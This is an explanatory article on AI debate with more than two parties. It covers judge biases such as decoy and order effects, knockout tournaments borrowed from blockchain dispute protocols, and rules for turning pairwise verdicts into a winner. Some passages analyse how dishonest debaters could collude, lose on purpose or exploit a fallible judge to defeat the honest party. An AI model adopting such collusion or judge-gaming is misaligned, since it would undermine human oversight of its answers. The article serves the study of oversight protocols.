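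A decoy has the opposite effect. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) describes the attraction effect, in which people change their choice between two options after someone adds a third that is worse than one of them in every respect, but not worse than the other in every respect. Suppose the bearing better explains where the crack started, and the weld better explains when it appeared. A new party blames faulty bolts, which explain both the location and the timing less well than the weld, but explain the timing better than the bearing. The official has no reason to choose the bolts, but hearing about them may make the weld look stronger.

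There is also a compromise effect, which *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes as people preferring an option once a new one makes it look like the middle choice. If one party's explanation would mean closing the bridge for a year, another that means closing it for a month may then seem moderate. Much of the interest in these effects comes from marketing, where people choose what to buy and no product is the correct answer. The effects may be weaker when the official can check facts, but a judge who can't check much will rely more on how the explanations compare.

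In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) looked for the same effects in Jev, a hosted model that gives a probability to each option on a list. They mostly asked it to sort customers' messages by what the customer wanted. For each message, they gave Jev the right label and the strongest wrong one, then added a third label and measured whether the odds between the first two changed.

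Every kind of option the researchers added changed the odds. Even a label from an unrelated subject, which took at most 0.1% of the probability, typically multiplied or divided the odds by about 1.2. A label similar to the wrong answer took probability from it, as the similarity effect predicts, but they found no attraction effect. Among banking messages where Jev had given the two labels similar probabilities, adding one unrelated or merely similar option changed its first choice in 14% to 16% of cases, while adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer changed it in 31%. Some of those changes were due to chance, since Jev's answers vary a little even when the list stays the same.

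Adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer split that answer's support. In cases where Jev had been torn, the right answer's probability barely changed, from 65.6% to 64.0%. The wrong answer and its paraphrase shared the other 36.0%, with 12.4% going to the paraphrase. A similar split could put an answer with a narrow lead behind a rival.

Rajput and colleagues also tried to remove the effect by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option. The other options then had almost no influence, but Jev picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often. So an official who judges each cause alone might avoid the decoy but still make more mistakes, because seeing the causes side by side also makes the differences between them clear.

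### Who speaks first

The closest human practice to a single verdict on four parties is British Parliamentary debating, in which a panel of judges hears one debate and ranks four teams from first to fourth. Opening Government and Closing Government support the motion, and Opening Opposition and Closing Opposition oppose it. The World Universities Debating Championships' *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023) sets out this format, with eight speakers across the four teams. Oxford Schools, a competition for school pupils, also uses it.

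Each team therefore competes with the other team on its own side as well as with its opponents, much as B and E would if both argued for the bearing. The panel might rank Opening Government first and Closing Government last. Such a ranking decides which team wins, but not whether the motion is right. In *Judges’ Guideline*, Schut (2007) tells judges to set aside their own opinion of the motion and assess the quality of the argumentation. British Parliamentary debating shows that people can rank four parties after one hearing, but it gives no evidence that the top-ranked party is the honest one.

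The format also gives the teams different opportunities. The opening teams can use the best arguments first, while the closing teams can answer more arguments. Tournament organisers assign positions in a draw. If the draw ignores team strength, a lasting difference in results between positions must come from the positions themselves. Developers of AI debate could also randomise the speaking order and compare results by position.

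Order affects model judges even when they see only two answers. When Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) swapped the order of two answers in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B changed 32%. More accurate judges were less sensitive to order, but all eight judges tested showed some sensitivity.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*, tested judges that saw four answers at once and had to pick the most factually reliable one. They ran each of 300 questions with the answers in seven different orders and combined the scores and rankings. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 86.00% to 91.33%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 86.33% to 89.67%. Repeating the same order brought no reliable gain, which suggests that a fixed order causes a systematic error that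 repetition can't average out.

Two parties can speak in only two orders, so it is practical for a judge to hear both, but four parties can speak in 24. The official could still balance the positions with four hearings, in the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, so that each party speaks once in every position. This wouldn't balance every effect of order, since B speaks immediately after A in three of the four. Each order would also need a different judge, because a human judge can't forget the first hearing before the second begins.

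### Many candidates at once or two at a time

If the other options and the order both affect the choice, a human judge might do better to compare two parties at a time. Researchers have tested this mostly with AI models that pick the best of several finished answers. Those answers don't argue with each other, so the findings concern the judge's side of the task and apply only partly to debate.

The clearest evidence favors comparing answers over scoring each one alone. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) used 5,000 prompts with four answers each to measure how much of the possible gain over a random pick an LLM judge achieved. When the judge scored the answers separately, it achieved 21.0%, and its scores were so coarse that 67% of pairs tied. In a separate test with two answers, asking the judge to compare them directly raised its share of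 the possible gain from 21.1% to 61.2%.

Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, found a similar advantage when choosing among eight solutions to each problem in mathematics, chess and other subjects. They put the solutions through a knockout in which model judges voted on each match, each considering one quality such as logical soundness. This gave the best result in 14 of 15 combinations of model and subject, ahead of methods that included approving each solution on its own. Neither study compared pairwise matches with judging the whole list at once.

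Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, did make that comparison. They gave the older model GPT-4o six chatbot answers to a question and asked it to rank them all at once. On pairs where the human judges had been unanimous, its ranking agreed with them 85.9% to 86.8% of the time, depending on how the researchers read its output. It did about as well when it saw one pair at a time, agreeing 85.6% to 87.3% of the time. Ranking all six at once took far fewer calls to the model, since six answers make 15 pairs and the researchers showed it each pair in both orders.

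The list was more sensitive to order than the other ways of ranking all the answers together. When Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to write down its preference for every pair before giving the list, agreement fell to about 84%. Having the official fill in a table of pairwise preferences during a single hearing may therefore not give the benefits of separate matches.

Results differ more on other material. *SEAL* (2026) compares one call that ranks all eight candidates with the 28 calls needed to judge every pair. The single ranking agreed less well with the full set of comparisons on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and on MMLU, which tests knowledge of many subjects. The judge may also get the pairs wrong, so agreement with the pairwise result doesn't show that a ranking is accurate.

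*Time to REFLECT* (2026) can measure accuracy because one candidate in each group is a verified piece of work by an AI research agent and the others contain failures. Judges found the verified work less often among four to seven failures than when they compared it with just one. The judges scored the candidates, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of reading them all together. Part of the drop is also unavoidable, because the verified work has to beat more rivals in a larger group.

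The extra reading seems to be only part of the difficulty of choosing from a long list. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that models chose less accurately as the number of candidates grew, and tests whether length was the cause by adding irrelevant text instead of candidates. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, up to 7,520 extra tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) lowered Qwen3-30B's accuracy by at most half a percentage point, and Phi-4-mini did slightly better with the added text. On the MIMIC task, though, Llama-3.1-8B lost an average of 6.5 points from a starting accuracy of 56%, so length alone can also reduce accuracy. Shorter speeches might therefore help a judge somewhat, but a judge hearing four debaters would still have four explanations to compare.

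The honest party's chance of winning also depends on how many others have the right answer. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model answered each question many times and a judge ranked the answers, which were shown with their reasons. The judge ranked correct answers above wrong ones more reliably on questions the model had answered correctly more often. This held even when the researchers fixed the proportion of correct answers that the judge saw, so the judge wasn't simply following the majority. Hard questions seem to lead to fewer right answers and less reliable judging. If the same is true of debate, the official will be least reliable on questions where B is the only party with the right answer.

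### A probability for each answer

The official could give each cause a probability instead of naming a winner. If the verdict were 31% for the bearing, 29% for the pier and 20% for each of the others, the engineers would know to inspect the bridge again before ordering a repair. If the official named only the bearing, they would not know how close the decision was.

*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used a judge of this kind, but with only two debaters. The debaters had read a passage that the judge couldn't see, and each defended one answer to a question about it. GPT-3.5 played all three roles in debates on 100 questions. After each of up to five rounds, the judge gave each debater a probability as its reward, with the two adding up to 1. The judge also either gave feedback or ended the debate with a vote.

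In the basic version, the judge often gave both answers a probability close to 50%. It nearly always let the debate continue, and became decisive only in the fifth round, when the researchers reminded it that no rounds were left. Its accuracy improved when they added random noise to the probabilities shown to the debaters and made the debaters' wording more varied. Neither change compared probabilities with a plain verdict.

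With two debaters, one number is enough to give the verdict. If A's probability rises by ten points, B's must fall by ten, so the argument that most lowers B's probability is also the one that most raises A's. With four, A can gain from an attack on B, C or D, and who benefits depends on how the official redistributes the probability that the attacked party loses. When B's photograph rules out the weld, the official should divide the weld's share among the other causes in proportion to their existing probabilities, unless the photograph also bears on those. Jev's results suggest that judges may not do this consistently. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports the same problem with survey questions, where removing an answer to which a model had given a low probability changed the relative probabilities of the others.

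### Warning signs in the verdict

Repeating the hearing with a different speaking order, or without one of the losing parties, can show whether a verdict depends on how the organisers set up the debate. If the bearing wins when B speaks last and the pier wins when C speaks last, the official can't trust either verdict. Similarly, taking the weld off the list shouldn't turn a win for the bearing into a win for the pier.

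Removing a party can also remove evidence, which may give the judge a good reason to pick a different winner. If the survey of the pier is removed along with D, the case for the pier becomes stronger. A fair test keeps the survey in the record and removes only D's claim that the lorries were to blame. Any change in the verdict must then come from the shorter list or from chance.

The organisers also need to repeat some hearings unchanged, as Rajput and colleagues did with Jev, to measure how often the winner changes by chance. If new judges pick a different winner in 20% of identical hearings, a different winner in 22% of reordered hearings is little evidence that order matters. With human judges this takes many debates, because each judge can hear a case fresh only once.

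A further test, based on Sornwanee's model, applies to debates in which the parties choose their own answers. Organisers can add or remove one party on questions whose answers they already know. If every party then switches from the truth to a lie, the incentives are at fault, and a more careful judge won't fix them. A verdict can pass all these tests and still be wrong, because a judge who always believes the most fluent speaker will pick the same winner whatever the parties' order and whichever rivals are included.

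## Splitting the contest into two-party debates

When the judge hears all four debaters at once, the choice between two of them can depend on which others are present. Splitting the contest into two-party debates avoids this, because the judge compares only two explanations at a time. In a knockout, for example, A might debate B while C debates D. The losers would drop out and the winners would meet in a final.

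Computer scientists have studied the same arrangement for delegated computation, in which a weak computer hands a long calculation to stronger, untrusted ones. Their proofs cover any number of parties but assume a referee that never makes a mistake. The results therefore show the best a knockout can achieve, and how close an AI debate comes to that depends on how accurate its judge is.

### Finding the first disputed step

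*Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) shows that a client that gives the same calculation to several servers can find the right answer as long as at least one server is honest.

Suppose two servers report different results. The client can't repeat the calculation, but it can act as referee. A calculation is a series of small steps, each of which changes the contents of the computer's memory, and the servers agree on what the memory held at the start. The client asks both what it held halfway through, which shows whether they first disagree in the first half or the second. As in the count of primes, the client keeps halving the disputed part until it reaches a single step where the servers agree on the memory before it but not after it. The client then carries out that step itself to see which server is wrong.

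The memory may be too large to send, so each server instead sends a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data. Nobody can feasibly find two different sets of data with the same hash. For a calculation of ten billion steps, the referee needs about 34 rounds of questions and then performs a single step.

Canetti and colleagues also suggested two ways to handle more than two servers. In the sequential version, all the servers join one search for the first step on which any of them disagree. The referee performs that step, removes every server that got it wrong and starts again. In the parallel version, every server disputes every incompatible result at the same time. The sequential version can take almost as many searches as there are servers. The parallel version is quick, but the honest server has to argue with all the liars at once. In both, the honest server's work grows in proportion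 to the number of rivals.

That growth is a serious problem on a blockchain, a shared ledger maintained by many computers that all repeat the same calculations. The repetition makes calculation expensive, so developers do most of it elsewhere and use the blockchain only to settle disputes. Anyone may join a dispute, so an attacker can join under hundreds of false identities and try to exhaust the one honest participant.

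### Why parties must commit to the whole calculation

In a knockout, each round halves the field and the honest party plays one match per round, so it needs to win only three matches to beat seven rivals and ten to beat 1,023. However, *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) explains why the simple version fails.

Several parties may report the same result, and this causes trouble because a dishonest party can report the correct result and then lose on purpose by giving false answers during the search. The honest party therefore can't let anyone else represent it. But if the two meet in the bracket, the referee has no disagreement about the result to settle. The referee could merge them into a team, but the dishonest party could then dispute what the memory held halfway through the calculation, and the referee would have to settle disputes within the team before the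 match could continue. In the worst case, colluding parties could force the honest one to prove every step, which would leave the referee with about as much work as doing the whole calculation.

The same thing could happen in the bridge debate. Suppose E argues for the bearing, as B does, and then concedes to A that the bearing was moving freely last month. If E speaks for both of them, its concession eliminates the right answer.

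Nehab and Teixeira's solution is to make every party commit at the start to the whole calculation as well as its result. In a calculation of four steps, a party hashes the state of the memory after each step. It then combines the first two hashes into a new hash, does the same with the last two, and combines the two new hashes into a single top hash, which is its commitment. When the search begins, the referee asks for the two hashes just below the top and checks that they combine to give the commitment. It repeats this on whichever half contains the first difference. A party that has posted the correct commitment can't later give a false answer, because the false hash would fail the check.

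Parties with the same commitment agree about every step, so the referee can safely treat them as one team. Any member may answer for the team, and the team loses by default only if nobody answers in time. A saboteur who stays silent can't stop the honest party from answering, so the honest party doesn't have to trust its teammates or even know who they are.

Suppose the calculation has $t$ steps and uses $s$ units of memory, each hash has length $k$ and there are $p$ parties. The honest party's own work then falls from the order of

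$$p\,(t+ks\log t)\quad\text{to}\quad tk\log s+(\log p)(t+k\log t+k\log s).$$

The sequential method multiplies all the work by $p$. In the tournament, the honest party does $tk\log s$ work once to build its commitment, and only the work for its matches grows with the logarithm of $p$.

Hashing the memory after every step takes a lot of computation, so Nehab and Teixeira also describe a version in stages. Parties first commit to states recorded at wide intervals. Once a match has narrowed the dispute to one interval, everyone on both sides commits to states recorded more often within it. If teammates disagree about what happened inside the interval, the team splits and its parts enter a smaller tournament.

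A test of the staged version used a program that calculated electricity bills from the meter readings of 100 households in about 10.2 billion instructions. One honest party faced 300 dishonest ones, which tampered with the readings or the results at different points. The honest party won the nine-round tournament, which took 128 minutes with all the parties running on one machine. Making its first commitment raised the honest party's calculation time from 109 seconds to 250.

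### Faster contests cost more

The rounds of a knockout must run one after another, which is a drawback if each takes a long time. On the Ethereum blockchain, designers assume that an attacker may be able to block an honest party's messages for up to a week in total, so they allow about a week, called a challenge period, before a party loses for not responding.

Deliberate losing can also cause long delays. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on the original dispute system of Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum. That system let each party take part in only one match at a time. In the attack, one dishonest party posts a false result while its confederates back the correct one. The confederates challenge it before any honest party can, and each loses as slowly as possible. With $N$ dishonest parties, this delays the outcome by roughly $2N$ challenge periods.

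BoLD, the replacement, also makes parties commit to the whole calculation, but it lets the honest side dispute every false claim at once. A dispute ends within two challenge periods regardless of the number of false claims, but the honest side's costs grow in proportion to that number. Alvarez and colleagues calculate that a dispute with eight false claims would take at most two weeks under BoLD and five under a knockout. The Arbitrum One network began using BoLD on February 12, 2025.

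A third design, from *Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024), is meant to keep both delay and cost low. It divides the claims into small groups, in which every claim plays every other. A claim that fails to win its group gets a mark but stays in the contest. With the recommended settings, each group has up to four claims, and a claim is eliminated after 21 marks. An attacker can't block messages for long enough to give the honest claim that many marks. Each new round groups claims with similar numbers of marks, which stops the attacker from sacrificing half its claims to keep the others free of marks.

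Nehab and colleagues compared the designs under an attack costing 3 million ether, Ethereum's currency. The honest party must be able to pay its deposit and expenses upfront, though it gets them back afterwards. The single-stage rows are for versions of the older designs that adopt Dave's more efficient way of committing to every step.

| Design | Deposit (ether) | Expenses (ether) | Delay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
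| Dave | 3 | 7 | 5 weeks |
| Knockout, single stage | 1 | 1 | 22 weeks |
| BoLD, single stage | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 week |
| BoLD, three stages | 3,600 | 461,539 | 1 week |

These figures come from the developers of Dave and the knockout, who have an interest in the comparison, but the pattern agrees with what BoLD's developers say about their own design. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (Lerner and Futoransky, 2025) adapts a knockout tournament to Bitcoin and lets the honest party pay for later matches with its winnings from earlier ones, so the money it needs at the start doesn't grow with the number of challengers.

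The judge's time is likely to be the scarcest resource in AI debate, and a knockout saves less of it than it seems to. Each match removes one party, so a contest among $p$ parties always takes $p-1$ matches. The honest party plays only a few of them, but someone has to judge them all. A parallel design would finish sooner only if several judges could work at once.

Dave's marks might be more useful, since they let a party survive a loss it didn't deserve. The blockchain designers can choose a safe number of marks because they assume a limit on how long an attacker can block messages, but there is no such limit on how often a human judge may be wrong.

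### What the honest party must be able to do

All these tournaments depend on the honest party winning every match it plays. If it can do that, it will win the knockout under any draw. The judge's verdicts in matches between liars don't affect this result, even if they form a cycle in which each liar beats the next. But at least one party must be honest. If the crack really began at the bolt hole that nobody mentioned, the knockout will still produce a winner, but that winner's answer will be wrong.

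To meet this condition, the honest party needs a dominant strategy, which does at least as well as any other strategy whatever the opponent does. An honest equilibrium is not enough, because liars in a bracket may depart from it, for instance by losing to one another on purpose.

Li and colleagues came closer to this in 2026. They proved that honest play is a dominant strategy for both debaters in the protocol described earlier, where Alice breaks a claim into smaller ones and Bob can pursue one of them. If Alice's claim is true, and she can break it down in a way that tolerates small errors and answer each part correctly, she always wins, whatever Bob does.

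An honest Bob has a harder job when the claim is false. Let $\rho$ measure how sensitive each breakdown is to errors, and let $d$ be the number of times Alice breaks the claim down. Bob then catches her in a single run with a probability of at least

$$\rho^{-d}.$$

In the example where Alice says that two-thirds of the papers support her, $\rho$ is 4. If she breaks the claim down three times, Bob may have only a 1-in-64 chance of catching her in each run, and he would need 293 runs to be 99% sure of catching her at least once. Repeating the debate works because a true claim never loses, so one loss is enough to reject the claim.

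In the bridge knockout, each match could have two parts. If A met B, B would defend the bearing against A's attacks, and A would then defend the weld against B's. B's claim would survive every run, while A's would almost certainly fail in one of them. If C and D met, both their claims might survive because neither attacker was trying to expose the other. The official could let either through, since B would face the one who advanced in the final.

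An older protocol, prover-estimator debate, gives the honest party a weaker guarantee. The honest party has a winning reply to each dishonest strategy, but the reply may depend on the strategy. An honest party that had to find a new reply for each opponent would be much harder to train for a bracket.

Even the 2026 result only partly meets the condition. Li and colleagues prove it for two parties debating a yes-or-no question, and the bridge knockout above extends their result. Their proof also assumes that the human judge always answers correctly. They show that the large number of runs is hard to avoid, since any protocol whose only information about human judgment comes from asking questions needs on the order of $\rho^d$ questions.

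Another protocol allows for a judge who may answer the same question differently on different occasions. As Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, restate the result, the defender of a true claim has a strategy that wins with a probability of at least two-thirds against any opponent. This holds for questions whose answers don't depend too heavily on small changes in the judge's responses. The guarantee covers every opponent, as a knockout requires, but two-thirds is a low figure for a party that must win several matches in a row. Over three independent matches, it guarantees only

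$$\left(\tfrac23\right)^3=\tfrac{8}{27}\approx 30\%.$$

Organisers would have to repeat each match many times to bring this close to certainty.

Some questions may not need opposing debaters. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally able systems, one of them truthful. In their alternative, a single AI system proves its answer to the judge, who spot-checks a few of the human judgments behind it. This works if the answer would stay the same even if a small share of those judgments were wrong. The number of checks is roughly inversely proportional to that share, so an answer that holds with up to 1% of the judgments wrong needs about ten times as many checks as one that holds with up to 10% wrong. Each party in the bridge dispute could then prove its case separately, without a bracket. But if an answer depends on every judgment being right, the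 judge would have to check them all.

The commitments are also hard to reproduce in an ordinary debate. Each party could file its full case before the draw, and the official could rule that anyone who departs from it loses. A referee can check a hash automatically, but a person would have to decide whether E's concession about the bearing contradicts what E filed. It would also be unclear when two cases are the same. If B blames lack of grease for the seized bearing and E blames rust, they agree on the repair but not on every step. Without a reliable check, the organisers should probably give B and E separate places in the bracket, so that E can lose only its own place.

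### A judge who is right 80% of the time

Suppose eight parties enter a knockout and only one is honest. Whenever it meets a liar, the judge picks the right side 80% of the time, and each mistake is independent of the others. The honest party must win three matches, so its chance of winning the contest is

$$0.8^3=0.512.$$

This is far better than a random choice, which would pick the honest party 12.5% of the time, but the honest party still loses almost half the time. With a perfect judge, doubling the number of parties only adds one more match for the honest party to win. With this judge, each doubling also multiplies its chance of winning the contest by 0.8, so it wins 41% of the time with 16 parties and 26% with 64.

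The judge can reduce these errors by hearing each match again with fresh arguments and going by the majority. In a best-of-three match, the honest party wins if the judge is right at least twice:

$$0.8^3+3(0.8^2)(0.2)=0.896.$$

If each match is decided by the best of three verdicts, the honest debater's chance of winning all three of its matches rises to $0.896^3$, or 72%. The contest then needs up to 21 verdicts instead of seven, though a match can stop early if one side wins the first two. If the judge is equally likely to favor either side when two liars meet, the contest takes about 17 verdicts on average.

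Extra hearings add the fewest verdicts in the final. The honest party must win every round, so making any one round best-of-three raises its chance of winning the contest by the same amount, from 51% to 57%. This takes at most two more verdicts in the final but up to eight more in the first round, because the judge doesn't know which of the four matches includes the honest party.

| Contest among eight parties | Verdicts needed | Chance that the honest party wins |
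|---|---:|---:|
| Knockout, one hearing per match | 7 | 51% |
| Knockout, best-of-three final only | Up to 9 | 57% |
| Knockout, best of three throughout | Up to 21 | 72% |
| Knockout, best of five throughout | Up to 35 | 84% |
| Round robin | 28 | Depends on the aggregation rule |

In a round robin, every party meets every other party, so one mistake doesn't eliminate anyone. The honest party would win an average of 5.6 of its seven matches, and each liar would win an average of 3.2 if the judge chooses at random between liars. This gives the honest party a clear advantage, but its chance of coming first depends on how the organisers turn the 28 verdicts into a ranking and break ties.

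A more accurate judge helps the honest party more than a longer contest does. A judge who is right 90% of the time gives that party a 73% chance of winning a knockout with one hearing per match, slightly more than the 80% judge gives it with up to 21 verdicts. This is a good reason to copy the search for the first disputed step as well as the bracket. If A and B can narrow their dispute to one fact that the official can look up, the verdict may be much more reliable than one based on comparing two long cases.

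An accuracy of 80% may also be optimistic. Carro and colleagues measured an accuracy of 57.6% for human judges of AI debates, and at that rate the honest party would win an eight-party knockout only 19% of the time. Their detective stories may be harder to judge than other questions, but moderate accuracy in single matches quickly becomes poor accuracy over a whole contest.

The arithmetic also treats all opponents as equally persuasive. In the final, the honest party faces a liar who has already won two matches before the same judge, so the judge's accuracy may fall from one round to the next. Repeated hearings average out only random errors, so they won't help if the official misreads B's photograph the same way each time.

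### Knockouts among model answers

Researchers have used tournaments to choose among answers written by AI models, which gives some evidence of how the method works with fallible judges. Guan and Du ran a knockout the same size as the example, and it nearly always gave the best result of the methods they compared. They used a panel of model judges, which should reduce errors in much the same way as repeated hearings.

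Google's AI co-scientist, a 2025 system in which AI agents propose research hypotheses, ranks them in a tournament. Each hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1200. Elo ratings come from chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should score about 91% against the opponent. The system compares hypotheses in pairs, using simulated multi-turn debates for the highest-rated ones. The winner gains points and the loser loses them, but neither is eliminated, so a promising hypothesis can recover from a mistaken verdict. Google tested the ratings on difficult science questions with known answers and found that higher-rated answers were more often correct.

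Both systems had an easier task than the judge of a debate with only one honest party. When a model writes eight answers to a question, several may be right, and one can win even if another has been knocked out by mistake. Suppose two of the eight are right and the judge again picks correctly in 80% of matches between a right and a wrong answer. In a random draw, the two right answers have a 1-in-7 chance of meeting in the first round, a 2-in-7 chance of being able to meet in the second and a 4-in-7 chance of being able to meet only in the final. The chance that a right answer wins is then

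$$\tfrac17(0.640)+\tfrac27(0.717)+\tfrac47(0.778)\approx 0.741.$$

A second debater with the right answer therefore raises the chance of a correct outcome from 51% to 74%. If the organisers merged the two into a team, as in a refereed tournament, there would be seven entries, one would skip the first round, and the chance would fall to 53%. Merging does no harm when the referee is perfect, but with a fallible judge, a single mistake can then eliminate the right answer. Separate entries would help a popular wrong answer in the same way.

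None of these answers could be adapted to suit the judge or made to lose on purpose to help an ally, so the results don't show that an honest debater would win a knockout tournament against opponents trained to beat it.

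## Turning pairwise verdicts into one winner

A round robin gives the organisers a verdict on every pair of parties, but they still have to turn those verdicts into one winner. This is easy if one party has beaten all the others. Voting theorists call such a party a Condorcet winner.

If no party has beaten all the others, and no match ended in a tie, the verdicts must contain a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves this for three or more options. Every party has lost to someone, so you can move from any party to one that beat it, then to one that beat that party, and so on until you return to a party you have already visited. As in a knockout, a cycle among the other parties doesn't prevent a party that beats them all from winning.

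### Three parties and no clear winner

Suppose D drops out of the bridge debate, and the photograph of the weld is too blurred to settle anything. Twenty similar officials each hear the three remaining matches, with these results.

| Match | Verdicts | Share for the winner |
|---|---:|---:|
| A (weld) beats B (bearing) | 12–8 | 60% |
| B (bearing) beats C (pier) | 14–6 | 70% |
| C (pier) beats A (weld) | 13–7 | 65% |

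B is still the honest party, but loses to A more often than not.

Such a cycle can arise even if every official is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains the classic case, the Condorcet paradox, with three voters. One official ranks the causes A, B, C, from most to least convincing. A second ranks them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three then put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A.

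A single judge who weighs several considerations can also end up with a cycle. For each pair of causes, an official might ask which better explains where the crack started, when it appeared and how fast it grew, and side with the cause that is ahead on two of the three. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) looks for cycles in the test results of AI models. It compares two models at a time and counts each measure, such as accuracy, running time or length of output, as a vote for the model that does better on it. Cycles were widespread when both accuracy and efficiency were counted.

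A knockout would hide the cycle and make the draw matter more to the parties' chances than their arguments. If the likelier winner takes each match, the party that sits out the first match wins the contest. When C sits out, for example, A beats B and then loses to C. Upsets are possible with only one hearing per match, but the party that sits out still wins more than half the time (52.5% if A sits out, 59.5% if B does and 51% if C does).

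### Counting wins

Copeland's rule picks the party that won the most matches. Here each party has won one and lost one, so all three tie. The rule treats an 11–9 win the same as a 20–0 win, so it ignores most of the evidence when the judge has heard each match many times.

Borda's rule picks the party with the highest average win rate. B has won 22 of its 40 hearings (55%), while A and C have each won 19 (47.5%). B wins because it beat C by a wide margin and lost only narrowly to A.

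But Borda's rule can fail to pick a party that beats every other. Suppose B beats both A and C by 11–9, and C beats A by 18–2. C then has 27 wins and B only 22, so Borda picks C even though B won both its matches. This is a serious fault in a debate, because the theory behind debate gives reasons to expect the honest party to beat each liar, but none to expect any particular score when two liars meet.

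Developers may adopt Borda's rule without meaning to. In a common method of training AI models, people compare pairs of answers, and a program learns to score answers in a way that fits their choices. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes a proof that the standard version of this method in effect applies Borda's rule.

The scores usually come from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each party a strength $\gamma$ and assumes that

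$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i+\gamma_j}.$$

A computer finds the strengths that best fit the verdicts. Elo ratings express the same strengths on another scale. When every pair has had the same number of hearings, the ranking matches Borda's. In the bridge example, A and C get a strength of 1 and B gets 1.22, a lead of about 35 Elo points. The model predicts that B will beat A 55% of the time, although the officials preferred A to B 60% of the time. No set of strengths can reproduce a cycle, so the model averages over the conflicting verdicts.

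Bradley-Terry scores are useful when there are too many pairs to hear. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) applies them to 1,271 arguments on 20 topics, using 13,952 comparisons, far fewer than the number of possible pairs. But *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that when preferences form a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the scores depend on which pairs were compared. If the organisers skip the match between C and A, A comes first, and the model predicts that A would beat C 78% of the time, when the true figure is 35%. Skipping A against B puts B first, and skipping B against C puts C first.

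Rankings of AI models often come from comparing each one with the same baseline model. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) instead compared every model with every other in a round robin and ranked them by Bradley-Terry scores. The ranking's correlation with a public leaderboard based on human votes rose from 95.0% to 96.4%, or from 82.1% to 86.3% on a stricter measure.

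### Overruling the fewest verdicts

Kemeny's rule picks the ranking of the parties that contradicts the fewest verdicts. The ranking B, C, A contradicts the 12 verdicts for A over B, the 6 for C over B and the 7 for A over C, a total of 25. The ranking A, B, C contradicts 27, and C, A, B contradicts 29. The other three rankings contradict more. B comes first again, because overruling A's narrow win over B breaks the cycle while contradicting the fewest verdicts.

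There is a statistical reason to count this way. Suppose the parties have a true order, and each verdict agrees with it with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. A ranking that contradicts $k$ of the 60 verdicts then makes the results as a whole likely in proportion to

$$p^{60-k}(1-p)^k.$$

As long as $p$ is above one half, the verdicts are more likely under a ranking that contradicts fewer of them. *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* traces the idea to Condorcet and credits Young with formalising it and showing that it leads to Kemeny's rule. If the officials are right 60% of the time, the verdicts are 2.25 times as likely under the ranking B, C, A as under A, B, C.

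The most likely ranking doesn't always put the most likely winner first, because a party's chance of being best is the sum of the probabilities of all the rankings that put it first. *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* notes that Young's treatment of this problem appears to be flawed and that later researchers formalised it. In the bridge example, B is both first in the most likely ranking and the most likely to be best. If all six rankings were equally likely at the start and the officials are right 60% of the time, B has a 61% chance of being best, A 26% and C 13%.

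Debates may not fit this model, because one answer may be right and the others wrong, with no true order among the wrong ones. If verdicts between two wrong parties are coin flips, only a party's own wins and losses are evidence of whether it is right. The party most likely to be right is then the one with the most wins, which is Borda's choice. If officials are right 60% of the time, B has a 63% chance of being right, and A and C have about 19% each.

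The choice between Borda and Kemeny therefore depends partly on how the judge makes mistakes. Borda's rule makes good use of the verdicts if liars are equally persuasive against one another. Kemeny's is safer if some liars are much more persuasive than others, since it always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one. Neither calculation allows for systematic error, so if many officials misread the photograph in the same way, the result will look more certain than it is.

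### Drawing lots

A maximal lottery picks the winner at random, with odds chosen so that no other party or lottery would beat it on average. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) describes it as the solution of a two-player zero-sum game. Each player names a party, or chooses one at random, and scores the margin by which that party beat the other player's. Collect the margins in a table $M$, and a lottery $x$ is maximal if

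$$x^{\mathsf T}My\ge 0$$

for every rival lottery $y$.

The margins in the bridge example are 4 for A over B, 8 for B over C and 6 for C over A. The lottery gives A, B and C odds of 4, 3 and 2 in 9. Against each party, its average margin is then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{against A:}\quad & \tfrac39(-4)+\tfrac29(6)=0,\\
\text{against B:}\quad & \tfrac49(4)+\tfrac29(-8)=0,\\
\text{against C:}\quad & \tfrac49(-6)+\tfrac39(8)=0.
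\end{aligned}$$

If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery picks it every time.

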